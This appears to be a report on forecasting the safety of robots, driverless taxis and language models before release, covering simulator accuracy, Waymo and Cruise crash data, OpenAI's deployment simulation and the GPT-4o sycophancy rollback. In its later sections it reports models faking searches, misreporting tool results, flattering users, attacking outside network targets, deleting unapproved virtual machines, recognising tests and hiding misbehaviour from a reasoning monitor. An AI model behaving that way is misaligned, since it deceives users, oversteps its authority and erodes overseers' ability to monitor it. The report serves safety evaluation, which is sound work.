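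The simulator also has to copy the place where the robot will work. The correlation between results in the real room and results in a set of other buildings, in the same simulator with sliding off, is only about 0.24, calculated from the published averages. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) also found a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general set of simulated tasks and results on real robots, compared with 0.895 for a simulation of the actual experiments. A manufacturer's results in a generic simulated hospital may therefore be a poor guide to any particular hospital. Scanning the building helps, and each of Kadian and colleagues' layouts took only about ten minutes to scan, but the scan has to be good. Deleting 5 percent of the scanned surface lowered the correlation by 23 percent.

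### Right order, wrong failure rate

Suppose three policies collide with someone on 1, 2 and 4 of every 1,000 real trips, and a simulator gives rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per 1,000. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real rates is 1, because multiplying all the rates by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation. But a hospital that permits at most one collision per 1,000 trips would approve all three policies based on the simulation, although two exceed the limit. This can happen when a simulator leaves out something that makes the task harder for every policy, such as people who stop suddenly.

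The correlation can also mislead because, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, it is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates and doesn't directly measure whether they are in the right order. Many studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by taking, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then averaging these differences over all policies. If the real success rates are 90, 85 and 40 percent and the simulator swaps the first two policies, the violation is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 percentage points. If it swaps the last two, the violation is 30 points.

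A developer can choose between two policies knowing only which is better, but a hospital needs to know the better policy's failure rate to decide whether it is safe enough.

### Learned video models

Conventional simulators calculate the physics of every object, so someone has to build a model of each one. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) instead trained a video model to predict what the robot's camera will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, and a second AI model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. This method ranked the policies in the right order, but the video model had trouble depicting contact with objects realistically.

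More recent studies report high correlations for robot arms. *WorldComposer* (2026) and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) use conventional simulation, while *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) use video models.

| Study | Comparison with real robots | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.88 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks | 0.91 |
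| *MolmoSpaces* | 752 real attempts to pick up an object | 0.96 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 matched sessions each | 0.98 |

The last result had a rank violation of only 0.002, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The video model received the first camera image and the whole sequence of actions from each session, so it didn't have to predict how the policy would react to new camera images. The real success rates are also uncertain in the smaller studies. With 20 runs, the measured rate of a policy that succeeds half the time can be off by 20 percentage points.

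Video models tend to make tasks look easier than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, with five real and 11 simulated runs for each combination, and both of its video models exaggerated how well the policies did. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause, which is that a video model may show a completed task after the robot has failed to grasp the object. For its baseline model, the line that best fits the data is

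predicted success rate = 0.919 × actual rate + 0.087.

The predicted success rate is therefore about 18 percent for a policy that actually succeeds 10 percent of the time and 91 percent for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the overestimate is largest for the weakest policies. Extra training on the consequences of different actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The actual success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the error could be larger for real robots. Even an error of 7.1 points is far too large for a hospital to tell whether a robot collides once in 100 trips or once in 1,000.

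Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. Video models generate each image in steps, and using fewer steps saves computation. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), models that had learned only to reconstruct images put two of three policies in the wrong order when they used two steps, while models that had also learned how scenes change over time kept the right order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A robot that keeps learning is likely to reach new situations, and the wall-sliding policies exploited a flaw. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are still valuable for ranking policies.

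### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A developer can measure a simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated situations, repeat a random few of them with the real robot, and estimate

real performance = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the repeated situations.

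If 700 simulated runs average 0.80, and the real robot scores an average of 0.06 less than the simulated one in 60 paired runs, the estimate is 0.74. Unlike the simulated average, this estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes it less precise.

The precision depends mainly on how much the differences vary. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, σ², and correlation c, the differences have variance 2(1 − c)σ², which is less than σ² only if c is above 0.5. Below that, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator and average the real scores.

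This correlation is not the same as the one in the table. The table's correlations are between policies, whereas c compares situations for a single policy, so it shows whether the situations that are hard in the simulator are also hard in reality. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know about its corridors. Badithela and colleagues measured it for two robot policies that pick up toy kitchen items, using about 120 real objects:

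| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between situations | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first case, the 90 percent confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The second and third cases use the same robot, simulator and policy. The fourth position was clearly harder both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator predicted that difference. With that position excluded, the remaining differences were too subtle for the simulator to give useful information about which situations were difficult. Some of the mismatch between simulated and real results is noise, since the same real trial can succeed once and fail the next time. Beyond a point, more simulation doesn't help. Even with 50,000 simulated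 runs, the uncertainty in the 60 paired trials still limited the result.

The method estimates averages and is of little use for measuring rare harm. If the simulator leaves out patients who step backwards into the robot's path, only the real trials can correct the estimate, but 60 trips without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 5 percent.

### Scoring a place before the robot enters it

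Another approach is to score the physical setting itself. Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, generated 300 cluttered courses and calculated five scores along a path through each one:

- the distance to the nearest obstacle;
- the average distance to an obstacle in all directions;
- the number of switches between blocked and open directions as one looks around, which reflects how many ways out there are;
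- the width of the space along its tightest axis;
- the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance.

A simulated robot ran every course ten times, five times with each of two standard navigation programs, and a small neural network was trained to predict its travel time from the five scores. The predictions were typically off by about 0.1 seconds per metre, and the average travel time was about 3.3 seconds per metre.

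Perille and colleagues then built five new courses out of cardboard boxes and ran 50 trials with a real robot. Courses with higher predicted difficulty took longer. For each additional second in the prediction, the real time rose by 0.96 seconds on average, but by 1.17 with one navigation program and 0.74 with the other, so difficulty depends partly on the robot's navigation program. The study measured travel time, adding a 30-second penalty in the simulated trials when the robot failed to arrive, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty scores predict collisions. Researchers still use the simulated courses, and *CeRLP* (2026) counts collisions on 100 of them, but it does so to evaluate a navigation method rather than the difficulty scores.

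People and stretchers also move, which these scores ignore. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking*, propose a score called survivability. One imagines a robot standing still at each of several places and calculates how long it would take for something to run into it. If tᵢ is that time at place i and T is a maximum, then

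survivability = average of min(tᵢ, T) over all places.

If the maximum is three seconds, a map where one place is never hit and another is hit after two seconds has a survivability of 2.5.

Shi and colleagues tested this score and several others in more than 1.5 million simulated trials, using 540 maps and a range of navigation methods. A trial failed if the robot collided or got stuck. Survivability had a rank correlation of 0.93 with success, compared with 0.50 for the share of the area that obstacles occupy. Obstacle share did badly because it ignores speed. Among maps where all obstacles moved at the same speed, its correlation rose to almost 0.8. The simulator had no sensor or steering errors, and there were no physical trials, so it isn't clear how well survivability predicts real collisions.

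A hospital could calculate this score without a robot by recording how people and stretchers move through a corridor and replaying their paths. The score is directly relevant to whether "stop when in doubt" is a safe baseline in that corridor, although the recording wouldn't capture that most people would walk around a parked robot.

A developer can also raise the difficulty in a simulator until the robot fails. *Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for an underwater robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. With up to eight fixed obstacles and nine moving at up to 1.5 metres per second, the collision rate averaged 1.1 percent, and 38 of the 40 combinations had no collisions. When the obstacles moved at 3 metres per second, the robot often couldn't get out of the way. The paper treats this as an operational boundary,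 a condition under which nobody should use the robot.

### Driverless cars in stages

Driverless taxis are the largest staged rollout of robots so far, and they rely on boundaries of this kind. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets and types of weather. Within it, a fully driverless car needs nobody at the wheel. Companies widen the domain as they gain experience, much as SafeOpt works outwards from settings already known to be safe.

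During testing, a person usually sits in the driver's seat and can take over. The company then removes the driver, while staff elsewhere can still answer the car's requests for advice, and later offers rides to the public and adds streets, cities and freeways. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give the mileage of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project:

| City | First year with driverless miles | Miles that year | Miles in 2024 |
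|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million |

The first stage limits harm but provides little information about safety. Human drivers in San Francisco had about 2.6 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, which works out to an average of 0.2 crashes in 70,000 miles. Waymo's cars would have had to crash more than 15 times as often as human drivers to have a 95 percent chance of at least one crash in that distance.

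Most of the case for opening a city therefore has to come from elsewhere. Waymo (2026) states that its system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. On its safety page, Waymo says it judges each new version of the software or hardware against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The page does not describe a difficulty score for each city.

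Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the reconstructed crashes include none.

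### What the crash records show

Two recent comparisons cover Waymo's driverless miles, excluding freeways. One is by Waymo, and the other is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those that injured anyone | Those a person would probably report to the police |
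| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated. It says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, as expected from the mileage calculations for rare harm.

The main difficulty in both comparisons is that companies have to report even slight contact, while people often don't report real crashes. Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues didn't adjust the human figures. The three of them read every incident report and decided whether a reasonable person would have called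 the police. They kept doubtful cases, which works against Waymo.

These choices greatly affect the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, although the periods and areas also differ. Waymo's cars still had 76 and 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the two comparisons. This is partly because driverless cars often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. That doesn't explain the fall in crashes that set off airbags, since airbags inflate in empty cars too.

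In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but that figure was based on only two crashes.

Waymo's figures by city also make it possible to check a simple difficulty score for a new city, namely how often people crash there:

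| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.1. Los Angeles has the second-lowest rate for people and the highest for Waymo. Five cities are too few for a firm conclusion, and Atlanta's rate reflects only about seven crashes, but these figures are no evidence that a city where people crash often will be especially hard for a driverless car. Many human crashes involve alcohol or distraction, which don't affect the car's own driving. The crashes it does have depend heavily on other drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54 of the 64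 crashes.

### Collisions the stages had not prepared for

In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, the dragging probably worsened the pedestrian's injuries. Cruise stopped running cars without anyone at the wheel that month, and its programme never recovered.

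Cruise had plenty of experience with ordinary crashes. Teoh and colleagues list 41 crashes of its driverless cars that might have warranted a police report, 38 of them in 2023, but only two involved contact with a pedestrian. This collision was worse because the car moved while a person was caught under or against it, and a fleet has very few chances to learn about that situation on the road. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271 million miles, or one in 39 million. A company that opens in a city after driving 70,000 miles will almost certainly not have had one. It has to create such cases in a simulator or on a test track, and someone has to think of them first. For example, a list of single collisions would omit one in which a second car knocks a person into the driverless car's path.

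Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so outsiders couldn't calculate its crash rate and compare it with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month and location, separately for supervised and driverless operation. This would let outsiders see whether each stage went well before the next one began.

In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. This was less unusual than the Cruise collision, since any company operating cars near schools can expect children to run into the road. If the investigators find that the car can't handle this safely, Waymo could temporarily narrow its operational design domain, for example by avoiding streets next to schools at the start and end of the school day.

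## Forecasting language model behaviour from recorded conversations and limited releases

Developers can test a new language model on records of past conversations to estimate how it would have responded, whereas nobody can send a new driverless car back through last month's traffic. The method resembles how software operators send a new version copies of real requests and discard its answers.

OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

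1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix a procedure for recognising each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

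Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and falsely claiming to have finished a task, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They counted cases by using another language model to label each reply. They made forecasts in advance only for GPT-5.4, and worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

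### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and these prompts predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show any change.

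Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so the result for all 27 cases is a better guide to how useful the method is. Predictions from the simulation were right in 20 of these cases, and predictions from the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who assumes that the rates will not change can also get a high correlation.

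Williams and colleagues therefore made "no change" the opponent in their main test, and registered the scoring rule before they looked at the results. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and the behaviour then occurs in K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66 percent of the time. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

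| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends mostly on the most common behaviours. The simulation would have beaten the "no change" forecast if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by more than twice as much if the tool results were excluded. It did better on behaviours whose real rate changed more. It was closer than "no change" for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine whose rate changed less.

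The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This happened 21 times as often as forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then replaced it in April after making the simulation more realistic. They had not yet looked at the outcomes when they registered the second set, but the model had been in use for weeks. Neither set beat a forecast of "no change". In a second registered test, the simulation scored better than the difficult prompts, but the researchers do not count that result as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

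### Searching for new misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the search in step 3 would have revealed it before release. This is limited evidence that the search works, because calculator hacking was fairly common and is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in these releases.

A similar search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and they assume that the search always finds anything that appears at least ten times.

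According to OpenAI, the method cannot forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which could help with rare failures if someone can tell which conversations are risky.

### Dividing the error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation treats the model differently from the real service, or because people say different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had later held with GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between this run and the real rate comes from the simulated environment. Any difference between the two runs comes from the users' side of the conversations. In symbols,

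forecast/actual = (rate on old conversations/rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations/actual).

Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 with the new conversations and 15 with the old ones. The simulated environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only a quarter too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the real service, a problem they have since fixed.

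Developers can check the environment before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations, where they already know the real rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, the median error in this check was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. OpenAI also compared the new model's simulated rates with the old model's simulated rates instead of the old model's real rates, a comparison that still gives the right ratio if the simulation halves both.

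No such check can show in advance how users will change. Users changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which offered similar features, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large increase in capability. The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week during a single release than from one release to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

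A developer can also easily lose the chance to carry out the final step, checking the forecast. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

### When the model uses tools

A conversation with a coding agent can include hundreds of commands that read and change files. If developers let an unreleased model run these commands on live systems, it may delete data or leak secrets, which are the harms they are trying to forecast. If they block the commands, the model can't do the task.

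Williams and colleagues have a second language model invent the response to each command. To make the responses realistic, they give this second model:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command can get the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely;
- a database of earlier commands and responses;
- access to online services that lets it read but not change anything.

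The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give. A convincing simulated response can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a permission that the real system would have refused, the simulation won't show what the new model does after a refusal.

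The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would misbehave severely in coding tasks, for example by deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the new model. This supports the method, but the prediction was not purely a forecast, because some of the simulated tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

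For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 severe cases in 54,218 simulated tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 on the same tasks, and the difference is too large to be chance.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Recorded conversations help because they look like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, and about the same share of simulated ones. In each set of ordinary tests, it recognised at least 98.9 percent of the examples as tests, usually from their format, such as an exam-style question.

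The advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra in coding tasks. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records. The original records came from several models, so the last figure is not strictly comparable. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe cases.

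That exclusion only works if the model's suspicions appear in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over this reasoning than earlier models and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor that counts misbehaviour reads the same reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 cases to 34 could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

### Conversations that outsiders can use

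Because only the developer has access to private records, Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent records. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one misbehaved more.

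Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest, by one measure about 37 times as large. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two messages from the user, which gives a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work. A hospital that wants to test a language model for its staff would probably learn more by replaying its own recorded questions, if it has permission to use them.

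### What this says about learning

Deployment simulation measures how a model behaves after training, so it doesn't show how hard an environment is to learn safely.

It could contribute indirectly if developers measured the same model in several settings. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes such comparisons, though not from recorded conversations. In one, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

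In another comparison, OpenAI tested models on simulated office work, with and without instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. The difference in difficulty between the two settings therefore depends on the model. These rates don't show how quickly a model would improve in each setting.

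To see how quickly a model learns, developers would have to repeat the measurement as training proceeds. Suppose a hospital trains an assistant on questions from two departments, and after each round of training it replays the same 100,000 recorded questions from each. In the emergency department, harmful answers fall from 80 to 40 to 20. In the pharmacy, they fall from 80 to 75 to 70. A single test at the start would have shown no difference between the departments, but the pharmacy is much harder for this assistant to learn. Nobody receives the replayed answers, so the hospital could find this out before the assistant learns from real staff.

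Over the course of GPT-5.6 Sol's training, OpenAI tracked how often the model's reasoning mentioned how someone would grade or monitor it. The rate fell considerably on some sets of tests, stayed low on others, and rose slightly across the training data as a whole. These results show that a rate can change differently in different settings, but they do not measure harm.

The rates from successive releases can't replace such a curve. Hateful replies per 100,000 went from 11 with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. Each release changed many things at once, and reducing hateful replies was only one of the aims.

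### The GPT-4o update

Replaying a recorded conversation shows the model's next reply but not how the user would have reacted to it. To learn that, developers need real users, and they usually start with a small group. In April 2025, a trial with a small group did not stop OpenAI from releasing a bad update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

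OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

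The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer the flattering answer. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 58 percent, and with 100,000 it runs from 54.7 to 55.3 percent. The larger test only makes the company more certain that most users prefer the flattering answer. Canary releases have the same weakness, because they compare versions only on the metrics that operators choose.

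OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the update, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings in the A/B test. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then raises the model's score in the test. A delivery robot that learns from staff ratings could likewise learn to please the nurses who rate it at the expense of patients who don't rate it.

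The harm can also build up slowly. A person who asks for advice every evening may become dependent on the model over weeks, but a short test records only whether they liked the answers. Replayed conversations have the same problem because the user's messages are fixed. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast, though an unrealistic environment could also explain the gap.

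OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra stage in which volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe problems that a rating misses, such as a tone that feels false. However, people who sign up to test a chatbot may be less vulnerable to flattery than those who rely on it for personal advice.

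### Restricted first releases

In 2026 the most capable models often went first to selected users. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore ran alignment tests that could block its use inside the company, then restricted its internal use for a period before making it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. Monitors checked all its work with tools and could alert staff to stop it. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that access outside the company initially went only to select organisations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also limit their most capable cybersecurity configurations to vetted users.

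Early users can reveal failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise. During GPT-5.6 Sol's internal use, an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, possibly destroying unsaved work. The employee objected and the model stopped. Early use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some of these appear only across the full range of real use, and describes how another model can find them from users' responses.

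However, a restricted release is not a random sample of that range. Companies choose first users they trust, partly to give defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers can find them. This is a good reason to restrict access, but it means the company learns little about misuse from the first stage. If one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use the model for an attack, a group of 5,000 vetted defenders may include nobody who would. The company could then see no attempted attacks for months and still know little about how well its safeguards would stop one. It has to get that evidence by paying people to attack the model.

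Vetted users may also have a different product from the public. OpenAI gives approved defenders a version of its models that refuses fewer requests about cybersecurity, and says that some of its published results for Astra come from this version rather than the default. Releasing such a model to everyone changes both the users and the safeguards. A developer that wants to learn from this step has to treat it as a new first stage, starting with a small random share of the public, however well the model did with the defenders.
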